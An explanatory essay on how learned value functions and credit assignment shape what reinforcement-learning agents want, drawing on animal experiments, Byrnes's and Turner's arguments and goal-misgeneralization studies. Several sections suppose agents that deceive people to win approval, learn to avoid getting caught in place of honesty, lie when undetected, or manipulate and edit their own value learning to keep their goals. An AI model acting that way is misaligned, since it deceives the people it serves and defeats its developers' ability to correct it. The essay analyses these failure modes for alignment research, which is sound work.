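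The cocaine example also has a confound. Most people who know that cocaine feels good also know that it is addictive and illegal, and those thoughts may cancel some of the appeal. Byrnes reports indifference, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether cocaine has no appeal or whether other thoughts cancel it.

### The salt-starved rats

A harder problem for premise 3 is that rats approached a cue for disgusting salt water as soon as they were short of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013) designed the experiment, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, to rule out learning as the explanation.

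Twelve rats learned that when a particular metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube would squirt salt solution straight into their mouths. The solution was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar solution, and a third lever signaled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

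Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats had partly gone back to avoiding the salt lever, though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

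The sample was only twelve rats, but the effect was large and appeared in essentially all of them. The rats wanted something that had only ever been unpleasant, even though they had not learned to want it from any new reward.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a modified version of the TD formula:

value of the cue = r + log κ + γ × V(next)

Here r is what the rat has learned about the cue, and κ represents the state of its body. In the state the rats trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unaffected. Salt hunger raises κ. If a cue had a learned value of −2 and log κ rose to 4, the cue's value would become +2.

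The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive. For only that lever to change, the rats' brains must have stored what it predicted as well as how bad it was. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) concludes that the rats worked out a new value on the spot from a mental model of what the lever led to, even though they had no memory of strong salt tasting good.

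Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) replaced his earlier account, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he now says contains lots of mistakes. In the new account, the injection left the rats' learned predictions, including the one for salt, unchanged and altered only the Steering Subsystem's response to them.

On this reading, premise 3 is still true of the learned predictors, but premise 2 left something out. Valence depends on several learned predictions, which innate circuits combine according to the state of the body:

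valence = f(learned value, predicted salt, predicted pain, … ; state of the body)

The function f is innate, so a change in the body can change what the animal wants within moments. In a machine, f would be code, and engineers might use it to redirect the agent quickly.

Byrnes isn't certain of this account. He notes that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that their feed probably tasted a little salty. If so, their value functions might have learned that salt is good when they were short of it, and applied this to a much saltier solution. That isn't his main guess, but he thinks researchers should check it.

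The experiment also does little to weaken the cocaine argument, which is about whether *believing* that something would be rewarding makes an agent want it. The explanation for the rats' behavior doesn't require them to have believed that salt would now taste good.

### Rats that had to learn from experience

A different experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, fits premise 3 well. As Byrnes recounts it, hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats didn't press the lever any more often than they pulled the chain. But other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever, pressed it much more than they pulled the chain. It seems the rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially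 good when they're thirsty.

The salt rats adjusted at once, while the thirsty rats had to learn. Byrnes suspects that this is mostly because the thirsty rats were further from their reward, in both time and steps. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever retracted. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. In his account, specific predictions such as "salt is coming" fade after a few seconds or a few steps, while the prediction of overall value extends much further. On this account, a thirsty rat at the lever would have had no specific prediction of the drink for its innate thirst circuits to respond to.

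A related result supports him. Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food while hungry, then tested them when full. They kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to get the food. The lever still had the high value it had acquired when they were hungry, and the prospect of food seemed immediate enough for fullness to matter only at the flap. A smell of food at the flap might also explain this, but a later study varied how distant the outcome was and found that experience mattered more for distant outcomes.

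Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this point, because in humans some specific predictions seem to extend further than the story suggests. He still thinks the prediction of overall value extends furthest.

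If he is right, the argument is strongest for long-range plans, which safety researchers worry about most. Innate circuits can quickly change how an agent responds to something a few seconds away. They have much less information about a plan that will take a year, so the agent's attitude to it depends mainly on learned value.

### Learners that have nothing left to learn

The conclusion also depends on the value function's learning being unfinished. If learning continued until every estimate was correct, the value of each plan would equal the reward it would bring. The agent would then behave like a reward maximizer even if it had never formed a concept of reward. This follows from the mathematics, and Byrnes accepts it.

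Turner explains how it could happen with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates for every possible situation and repeatedly updates each one using the estimates for neighbouring situations. Suppose the most rewarding thing in the world is a drug on another continent. Taking the drug gets a very high value. At the next update, being about to take it gets a high value, then being in the right city, then being on the plane. After enough updates, the high values extend back to the agent's home, and the agent sets out for the drug.

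Mathematicians have proved that algorithms like this find the best policy under certain conditions, such as trying every action in every situation often enough. Turner argues that no real agent can meet these conditions. A robot that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, and people can live their whole lives without trying cocaine.

His reply works better for some agents than for others. A robot learning in the real world can't make many fatal mistakes, but a program in a simulator can drive off the same cliff a million times. An agent can also get accurate values for things it has never tried if it generalizes well from things it has. So a heavily trained agent may come close to maximizing reward within the range of situations it has practised. The gap between reward and value should be widest where the agent has little experience.

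An agent that understands its own learning may also deliberately keep its values from shifting toward reward. Turner imagines a person pressing a button to reward a robot when it puts trash in a bin. By the time the robot understands the button, it already cares about the trash. It can predict that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button more and clean up less, so it leaves the button alone. People refuse cocaine for similar reasons. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee this effect.

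### Means that turn into ends

An agent of this kind doesn't keep a separate list of the things it wants for their own sake. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, the thought "I'll take out my phone and check Twitter" appealed to him only because of its second half. After many repetitions, credit assignment gave value to the first half too, and he began reaching into his pocket without knowing why.

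The same process gives value to a sweet wrapper. A value function stores how good something seems but not why, so a means that has often led to something good can end up with the same kind of value as the good thing itself. Byrnes guesses that the brain treats the two alike when it decides what to do. He thinks this explains why people can be unsure about their own ultimate goals. In one survey, only some people said they valued the existence of beautiful things for its own sake, even deep underground where nobody would ever see them. Byrnes expects that many people would need a moment to think before answering, which would be odd if the brain already kept a list of final goals.

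Habits formed this way can outlast their purpose. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing it after the food has lost its appeal. In the same way, an artificial agent that has often needed money or computing power to earn reward might come to want these for their own sake, and keep collecting them when they no longer serve any purpose.

Designers can also mix up means and ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. In Byrnes's agent, the learning process can produce this confusion even if the designers avoid it.

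In Byrnes's agent, a want that began as a means can compete with the original goal. This is another way the agent differs from an observation-utility agent. An observation-utility agent's utility function defines its goals, and everything else it does is a means to them.

### The claim that survives

The argument holds for an agent that has left many possibilities untried and plans by scoring its thoughts with predictors trained on past rewards. What such an agent pursues depends on its current learned values and on how its innate circuits combine them with its other predictions. Learning that a plan would bring great reward makes the plan more appealing only to the extent that the agent already values reward or something else it now expects from the plan. To predict what the agent will do, its designers would therefore need to know what it has come to value as well as what its reward function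 rewards.

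## How value attaches to the wrong concept

Reward is only a number, so an agent can't tell from the reward alone what caused it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is pleasantly surprised to win a prize. Their brain can credit the win to hard work and skill, or to the lucky underwear they wore that day. An agent pursues whatever it credits for the reward, so crediting the wrong cause makes it want the wrong thing.

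### The active thought gets the credit

As a first approximation, Byrnes thinks that whatever thought is active when reward arrives gets the credit. Supervised learning does this by default. In the simplest kind of predictor, each concept has a weight, and the value of a thought is the sum of the weights of the concepts in it. After each reward, the predictor corrects its weights:

change in a concept's weight = α × error × x

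The error is the reward minus the prediction, and α is the learning rate. The factor x is 1 if the concept is part of the current thought and 0 if it isn't, so a concept the agent isn't thinking about keeps its old weight. All active concepts change by the same amount, whether or not they had anything to do with the reward. When Byrnes bites into prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, the idea of eating it gains value, and the idea of the café would gain just as much if he happened to be thinking about the café too.

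Nobody chooses which concept gets the credit, and Byrnes describes credit assignment as a dumb algorithm. However, experiments on animals show that it is more selective than this simple rule.

### Built-in limits on what can get credit

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they drank. They then shocked some rats and made others ill, in some cases with X-rays. They later tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the water that came with the light and noise but not the sweet water. The sick rats did the opposite.

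All the cues had been present each time, so the simple rule predicts that they would all become unpleasant. The researchers got the same result with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste.

Byrnes suggests that each Thought Assessor receives only some of the brain's information. The one that predicts nausea might get input about tastes but not about sights and sounds, so it can only learn to link nausea to tastes. This limit speeds up learning because there are fewer candidates. It works well for a wild rat, whose nausea usually comes from something it ate. But if an X-ray machine causes the nausea, the predictor will wrongly link it to a taste.

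### Credit that depends on timing

Suppose someone is walking down the street, thinking about last night's television programme, when a stranger punches them in the back. If the predictors updated at once, they would associate the pain with the programme, and thinking about it would bring on a dread of back pain. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this because attention jumps to the punch before the predictors update. He allows that the programme might still become slightly associated with the pain.

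Nausea needs a different timing rule, since bad food can take hours to make an animal sick. In a companion paper from 1966, Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling reported that rats learned to avoid a taste even when the illness came long after they drank. Animals seem able to learn across delays of several hours with tastes but not with other kinds of cue. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), who found that neurons in the brain's taste area enter a special chemical state for several hours after they fire. He therefore amends his rule for nausea so that credit goes to whichever neurons are in that state when the nausea arrives, even if the animal is no longer thinking about the food.

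One of Byrnes's readers described a brother who liked mushrooms as a child. One day he ate some at a restaurant, then got carsick on winding mountain roads and vomited. He has hated mushrooms ever since, and knowing that the roads made him sick doesn't seem to have helped.

### The first good predictor keeps the credit

Credit also depends on what the agent has already learned. Leon Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described experiments in which rats pressed a bar for food while a three-minute noise or light, or both together, warned of a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear with a ratio:

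suppression ratio = presses during the warning / (presses during the warning + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.5 means the warning has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing altogether. After training, Kamin turned on the light alone.

| Training | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together 8 times | 0.45 |
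| Noise 24 times, with no light | 0.44 |

Two groups of rats saw a light before a shock equally often. The light frightened the first group, but the second group reacted to it no more than rats that had never seen it paired with a shock. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Byrnes calls it "finders keepers", because the first concept to predict a reward or punishment well tends to keep the credit.

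Most of the rats evidently noticed the light, although Kamin had suspected that they were too absorbed by the noise to do so. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 were less frightened the first time the light came on with it, and only 17 were more frightened. When the noise and light came together without a shock, the rats started treating the combination as safer than the noise alone after a single trial.

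Kamin concluded that rats learn from a shock only when it surprises them, and tested this by making the shock four times stronger once the light was added. The ratio for the light fell to 0.14, so these rats learned to fear it. Rats that had the strong shock from the beginning showed blocking again, with a ratio of 0.36. Rats also learned about the light when an unexpected second shock came five seconds after the first. Kamin wondered whether a surprise makes an animal search its memory of the last few moments for a cause. This idea resembles the backward-looking theory that the San Francisco group proposed 55 years later.

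### Blocking in numbers

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned the idea of surprise into an equation. For each cue that is present,

change in V = α × (λ − total V of all the cues present)

V is the value a cue has gained, and λ is the size of the outcome. The part in brackets is the prediction error, so this is the earlier weight rule with the error written out. All the cues share one error, so if one cue already predicts the outcome, the others gain no value.

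Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.5. Cue A appears alone for five trials, and then cue B joins it.

| Trial | Cues | Error | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0 |
| 6 | A and B | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 7 | A and B | 0 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

B gains 0.016 on the sixth trial and nothing after that. If both cues had been present from the start, each would have gone straight to 0.5. With a smaller learning rate, B would take longer to level off but would still gain only half of the error A had left.

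Kamin's rats fit this pattern. When he gave blocked rats four more trials with the light alone, they learned to fear it somewhat faster than rats that hadn't seen it before, so they had already learned a little about it. They learned all of this on the first trial that combined the noise and the light, since rats given one combined trial later learned just as fast as rats given eight.

A more noticeable cue can also gain most of the value without being trained first. When Kamin trained rats with a light and a faint noise together from the start, the light alone gave a ratio of 0.03 and the noise alone gave 0.42. In the equation, a more noticeable cue has a higher learning rate. If A's rate is ten times B's, A ends up with a value of about 0.91 and B with about 0.09.

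Psychologists have found that the equation gets many details of learning wrong, but it is still a good rough guide to how cues compete. Many artificial learners use an update of the same form.

### An agent that learned about approval first

Suppose developers reward an agent for helping people. Early in training it can recognise approval, such as smiles and thanks, but it has no concept of human benefit, meaning people's lives going better. Almost everything it is rewarded for also earns thanks, so approval reaches a value of 0.97. Later the agent learns enough about people to form the concept of benefit. By then approval already predicts the reward, so benefit gains a value of only 0.016.

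This agent may understand human benefit better than its developers do. But a plan to fix a fault that nobody will ever know about scores only 0.016, because it would help people without winning their approval. A plan to convince people that a useless product has helped them scores 0.98, because they would approve. The developers might see no sign of this during training, because helping people was usually the way to win their approval.

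The example is simplified, because in a large neural network the concept of benefit would probably overlap with older concepts and take on some of their value. Approval still has an advantage, since an agent is likely to learn about it earlier and it is easier to notice. A smile is immediate and obvious, while the benefit of good advice may take years to appear.

The example also assumes that the reward depends on benefit. If the reward instead comes from a button that people press when they are pleased, credit assignment correctly attaches value to approval, and the mistake is in the reward function.

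### Undoing the block with dopamine

Waelti and colleagues (2001) used a blocking design to study dopamine neurons in monkeys, and found that the neurons responded little or not at all to juice that an earlier picture predicted. If blocking happens because there is no prediction error, an artificial error should undo it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* by supplying the missing dopamine signal.

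Researchers trained rats for about two weeks to expect sugar water when they heard a sound. For the next four days, a flashing light came on with the sound. Some of the rats had a genetic modification that let the researchers activate their dopamine neurons through an optical fibre, which they did for one second each time the sugar arrived. One comparison group got the same stimulation between trials instead. Another got the stimulation with the sugar but lacked the modification, so the stimulation had no effect on their dopamine neurons.

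The next day the researchers presented the flashing light alone. On the first trial, the rats whose dopamine neurons had been stimulated at the moment of reward spent more time at the sugar port than either comparison group. They had learned about the light, which blocking would normally have prevented. It seems unlikely that the stimulation simply made sugar more attractive, because it didn't make rats prefer a flavour they had drunk during stimulation.

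The statistics are less clear-cut than the conclusion. Over all three test trials, the effect of stimulation fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). In the same team's earlier demonstration of ordinary blocking, the difference was clear over three trials but not on the first trial alone. A second set of experiments gives the result more support. When the researchers stopped giving sugar but activated the dopamine neurons at the time it was due, the rats kept going to the port for longer than the comparison groups did.

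Dopamine may do more than attach value to cues, since other experiments have found that it also helps rats learn that one neutral event follows another. Steinberg's rats may have learned that the light predicted sugar without coming to value the light itself. Either way, the experiment supports the idea that an error signal determines whether an animal learns about a redundant cue.

### Mistaken causes and superstitions

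Even when the learning rule works normally, an agent can assign credit to the wrong concept because it misunderstands what happened. *The technical alignment problem* gives an example in which Tessa punches someone in the stomach. The victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and afterwards feels nervous around Jessa. The victim's idea of Jessa was active when the pain arrived, so that idea acquired negative value. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it misidentified which of its actions had earned a reward.

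Some cases are harder to classify. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and thinking she was falling in love, then finding out that evening that she had the flu. Byrnes used to count this as a failure of credit assignment. Since January 2026 he has described it as an innate reaction that occurred for an odd reason, followed by credit assignment that worked as it should.

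Byrnes's other example is superstition. In the classic experiment, reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight developed rituals. One turned counter-clockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums. A bird that had started hopping from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped coming.

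Skinner proposed that a bird happened to be doing something when food appeared and therefore did it more often, so the next delivery was more likely to come while the bird was doing the same thing. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. If he was right, this is a very pure case of credit going to whatever was happening at the time.

Later evidence weakened this explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, fed four pigeons at timed intervals, whatever the birds were doing, and recorded each bird's behavior in every second between deliveries. Over dozens of sessions, nearly all of them came to peck at the wall near the food opening just before food arrived. The turning and wing-flapping came soon after the previous meal and rarely coincided with food. Accidental credit should have strengthened whatever each bird was doing when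 food arrived, which would probably have differed between birds.

Staddon and Simmelhag argued that pigeons peck because they expect food. They cited a 1969 experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lit disc even when each peck cancelled the upcoming food, which is very hard to explain as learning from reward. In Byrnes's terms, the pecking looks more like salivation, an innate response to a learned prediction. Skinner may still be right about some of the rituals. His hopping bird eventually stopped when he withheld food, and started hopping again when he resumed it. The second time he did this, the bird started walking around the cage instead and never hopped again. But his pigeons are weaker evidence for misplaced credit than their fame suggests, and the lucky underwear is probably a better example.

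### When the right concept is missing

Credit can go only to concepts the agent has. If nothing in the world-model closely matches what the reward function rewards, the credit goes to the nearest concept. This is certain to happen early in training, when the world-model is nearly empty, and it can happen later.

Developers might reward an agent for honest reports before it has a concept of honesty. If it already has concepts of reports that match the company's records and reports that nobody complains about, both concepts will gain value. If it later learns what honesty is, those concepts will already predict the reward, so honesty will gain little value, an effect called blocking. The order in which an agent learns its concepts can therefore affect what it ends up wanting, even if its final understanding of the world is excellent.

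People and machines may also form different concepts. Byrnes points out that some human concepts, such as ghosts, don't correspond to anything real. A machine might lack some of the concepts people care about and have others that people have never thought of. Developers who watched such an agent earn its rewards could easily assume that it had come to value the concept they had in mind.

### Thinking the right thought at the right time

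If credit goes to the active thought, an agent that can predict when a reward will come can partly influence which thought gets the credit. Suppose developers reward an agent for obeying the law, and the agent would rather not become law-abiding. Each time the reward is due, it concentrates on being watched by an inspector. The thought of being watched gains value, and once that thought predicts the reward well, obedience gains little because the reward is already expected, an effect called blocking.

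Byrnes doubts that people can directly change their own value functions. He once started crying when his boss yelled at him, although he very much wanted not to, because the predictor for tears isn't under voluntary control. He thinks someone who hates a thing and wants to like it can probably learn to indirectly, with enough planning and self-awareness, by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments. His evidence for this is mostly introspection. A machine might have an easier way, since it may be able to break into its own software and edit the value function.

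An agent would need a motive to interfere with its own credit assignment. Byrnes distinguishes between valuing obedience to the law and wanting to be an agent that values it. He expects the two to agree in most cases, because an agent that wants to obey the law can see that continuing to want this will lead to more obedience. People often have desires they wish they didn't have, and he thinks the reason is almost always pride or shame about how others see them. A mismatch could be useful if an agent doesn't care about the law but wishes it did, and its developers should then hope that it succeeds in changing itself. Agents may also interfere with credit assignment simply to keep their current goals.

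### Whether more experience corrects the mistake

Further training sometimes fixes these errors. The agent from the earlier example values approval at 0.98 and benefit at 0.016. If it wins approval without helping anyone and gets no reward, the error is −0.98 and the value of approval drops to 0.49. The next time it really helps someone and gets thanked, the two values together predict a reward of only 0.51. The actual reward is 1, so the value of benefit rises to 0.26. If these two kinds of experience keep alternating, after ten rounds the value of approval falls to about 0.06 and the value of benefit rises to about 0.94.

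Byrnes accepts that a better predictor can displace the first one in this way. Blocking also doesn't seem to permanently impair learning about the blocked cue. In one experiment, rabbits that had previously been blocked from learning about a light later learned about it as quickly as rabbits with no such history.

But the correction happens only if one concept sometimes occurs without the other during training and the reward function responds to the difference. More of the same experience doesn't help. Kamin greatly increased the number of trials with noise and light together, and blocking remained complete. If approval and benefit always occur together in training, a million more examples will produce no error and won't change the agent's values. When one later occurs without the other, the agent's behavior will depend on how its value function generalizes, since several concepts may fit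 the same history.

The timing of the repair also matters. When Kamin taught rats that the noise was harmless before he added the light, they learned about the light normally. When he did so only after the trials with both, the light stayed blocked. Developers who discover that their agent values approval therefore can't fix the problem just by training that value away. They would also have to reward the agent again for benefiting people, when approval no longer predicts the reward.

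Some mistakes also prevent the experience that would correct them. The person who is nervous around Jessa may avoid her and never find out that she is harmless. Similarly, an agent that undervalues something will seldom choose it, so it gets few chances to learn better. An agent that overvalues something will pursue it and may soon be disappointed. That is useful in training, where the disappointment does little harm, but a deployed agent might deceive a great many people to win their approval before it is first disappointed.

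## How learned values generalize to new situations

Suppose an agent sometimes lies in training, and its developers catch every lie and deduct 1 unit of reward each time. The agent could learn that lying is bad, that getting caught is bad, or some mixture of the two. All of these fit its experience equally well, but they lead to different behaviour once the agent can lie undetected.

### Many value functions fit one history

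Byrnes mentions this pair of lessons in *The technical alignment problem*, and some arithmetic makes the problem precise. Give the value function two features, "lied" and "was caught", whose weights add up to the value of a thought. In training the two features always occurred together, so the rewards put only one condition on the weights:

weight of "lied" + weight of "was caught" = −1

Any pair of weights that meets this condition predicts every training reward perfectly. Now the agent thinks of a lie that nobody would detect and that would bring a reward of 0.7 in some other way. The value of telling it is 0.7 plus the weight of "lied".

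| Weight of "lied" | Weight of "was caught" | Value of the undetected lie | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.3 | Stays honest |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | Lies |
| 0 | −1 | +0.7 | Lies |
| −3 | +2 | −2.3 | Stays honest |

The agent stays honest only if the weight of "lied" is below −0.7. The last row describes a strange agent that hates lying and likes getting caught, but it fits the history as well as the other rows do.

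The usual learning rule leads to the weights in the second row. Both weights start at 0 and change by equal amounts. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first caught lie takes each weight to −0.25, the second to −0.375 and the third to about −0.44. Both approach −0.5, and the agent then judges the undetected lie worth telling.

This is an example of a general result. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that when many sets of weights fit the data exactly, gradient descent on a linear problem ends at the set closest to where it started. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves the same for learners that update after each example, as long as the steps are small enough. Of all the pairs that add up to −1, (−0.5, −0.5) is the closest to (0, 0).

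An agent's final values depend on what it has already learned. Suppose it has learned from other misdeeds that getting caught is worth −0.6. Only −0.4 is left to explain, and the two features split it equally, so lying ends at −0.2 and getting caught at −0.8. The agent now values the undetected lie at +0.5. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that learning would follow a similar order, with "don't get caught being misleading" coming before "don't be misleading", because people who catch the agent get annoyed right away.

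A feature's prominence in the agent's thoughts also affects its share of the blame, which can work in the developers' favour. If "lied" is twice as strongly active as "was caught", it gets four times as much of the blame, because a more active feature gets a larger weight update and each unit of its weight also has a larger effect on the estimated value. Lying then contributes −0.8 and getting caught −0.2. The undetected lie is worth −0.1 overall, so the agent stays honest.

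The example assumes that the agent already has a clear concept of lying, that the two features don't overlap, and that values add up. None of these assumptions would hold in a large network. It would learn a different value function, but many others would still fit the same rewards. Byrnes points out that a value function that assigns value to the reward signal itself fits every possible history. If "my reward signal fell" is a third feature in the example, learning from zero gives each feature a weight of −1/3, and the agent values the undetected lie at +0.37.

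One hope is that learning favours simple concepts and that the intended concept is the simplest. In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that a model of human values might be simpler than a model of exactly how the developers collected their data, and that noise in the data would push the agent toward the simpler one. Byrnes doubts that this helps with lying. An agent has to track what the other person believes both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught, so he sees no reason for honesty to be the simpler concept.

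### Evidence from trained agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how starting points and prominence affect real agents. They rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, each agent chose between pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar, in more than 250 kinds of test maze.

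The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and shape usually influenced them more than colour. Values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value the second object's new feature much less, which resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats. Brown and Young predicted much of this with a simple model in which each stage of training moves a few weights to the nearest point that fits the current goal. The lying example has the same geometry. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than starting points alone would suggest. Brown and Young studied the agents' behaviour and did not examine what their critics had learned.

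Other researchers have examined what the critic learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. Its critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor walked through every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, found a much better critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one part of a scene at a time and recorded how the estimate moved. The critic had learned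 that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the states they tested, it gave its highest value when a diamond was in view *and* the agent had the pickaxe. It also treated a full inventory as a sign that little reward was left. Swapping in items from late in the game lowered its estimates for both early and late scenes in 89% of cases. That shortcut is often accurate, since the game rewards each achievement only once, but Naderi and colleagues think the critic sometimes relies on it too heavily.

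Training situations that separate the right goal from the wrong one can correct the agent's values, but only if they are common enough. If only one lie in a thousand is punished without the victim noticing it, an agent that cares only about being caught by the victim loses almost no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An ideal version of this method prevents the problem in theory, but the existing versions only reduced it in experiments and sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods like this don't help if the reward function can't detect the lies, because more practice would then only teach the agent to tell them.

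### Plans unlike anything in training

Generalizing learned values is harder for an intelligent agent because it keeps thinking of new things. Byrnes's examples include inventing something, killing its operator, hacking into its own reward signal and opening a wormhole to another dimension. The agent's value function has no reward data on these and can only score them by how much their parts resemble older thoughts. Byrnes calls this process "fraught" and adds that new ideas are the whole point of intelligence.

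Errors in the scores would do less harm if the agent chose among plans at random, because overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out. But a planner looks for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the critic has overestimated it. Suppose every plan is really worth 0, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The more plans the agent considers, the better the best one looks:

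| Plans considered | Average score of the best-looking plan | Real worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

A faster planner with the same critic will therefore be more enthusiastic about its chosen plan, with no better reason.

These numbers assume that the errors are independent and that all plans are equally good. Real plans differ in value. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 but has a true value of about 2.3. Half of its score is error, but the agent still does much better than it would by picking at random.

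The problem is worse if the critic's errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, as we should expect. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 familiar plans, with errors of the usual size, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, with errors three times as large. If every plan is really worth 0, the highest-rated familiar plan looks worth 3.2 and the highest-rated unfamiliar one 9.7. If the unfamiliar plans are worth −5 on average, the highest-rated one still looks worth 4.7, so the agent will usually choose it. The search therefore favors the plans that the critic judges least accurately. The critic in LeCun's design has the same weakness.

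Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 experiment with Atari games, in which the reward function itself was learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, presumably because that usually leads to the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching anyone.

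A planner can also get around a correct valuation. One of Byrnes's commenters gives the example of someone whose fastest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. The person thinks of wearing a mask, and their dislike of the smell doesn't count against that plan. The commenter expects that an intelligent agent with a learned dislike of misleading people, if it strongly wants something else, will similarly look for a plan that misleads people without triggering the dislike. The commenter also doubts that "don't get caught" needs to be a learned value, since any agent with a hidden plan has a practical reason to avoid detection. Byrnes replies that an agent can have both the practical reason and the learned value, just as a runner may want to avoid stubbing a toe because it would spoil a race and also simply because it hurts.

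### Pessimistic critics

Engineers can train several critics and check where they disagree. Averaging the critics' estimates helps if their errors are independent. With four critics, the standard deviation of the error in the average estimate falls from 1 to 0.5, and the highest-rated of 1,000 worthless plans scores 1.6 instead of 3.2.

A more cautious agent uses the lowest score from any critic. Suppose three critics in the lying example start from different random weights and learn weights of −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1 on lying. In each case the weight on getting caught brings the total to −1, so all three predict the training rewards perfectly. But they score the undetected lie at −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6. The lowest score is negative, so the cautious agent doesn't lie.

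This works only because the critics started from different estimates. If all three had started from zero, they would have agreed on +0.2 and the agent would have lied. Critics trained on the same history with similar networks are likely to share many mistakes, which comparing them won't reveal.

Caution will also make the agent reject many good plans simply because they are new. Byrnes thinks this rules out methods that keep an agent's behaviour close to its behaviour in training. He expects that safe AGIs will have to invent unusual strategies to compete with rogue ones that have no such limits.

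Another response is to ask a person. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm for the coin game that forms two hypotheses about the true reward and lets a person pick the right one. The choice is easy when one picture shows the coin and the other shows a wall. It would be much harder if the hypotheses differed only in how much reward they assigned to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Better critics would reduce the problem at its source, but current ones can perform poorly outside their training data. *WCM* (2026) reports that replacing the critic in one robot-training method with a constant zero made the robot better in unfamiliar situations, when compared at a similar level of skill in familiar ones. The researchers suspect that the critic had overfitted. With their own design, they found no decline in unfamiliar situations during the first 500 steps of training. *Bringing Value Models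 Back* (2026) compares two critics for language models that solve mathematics problems. A generative critic, which produces its estimate the way a language model produces text, was only modestly more accurate than a conventional one on familiar problems, but its error was less than half as large on a set of harder competition problems. Both studies used critics to guide training, so they don't measure what happens when a planner searches for a critic's mistakes.

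### When a valued concept dissolves

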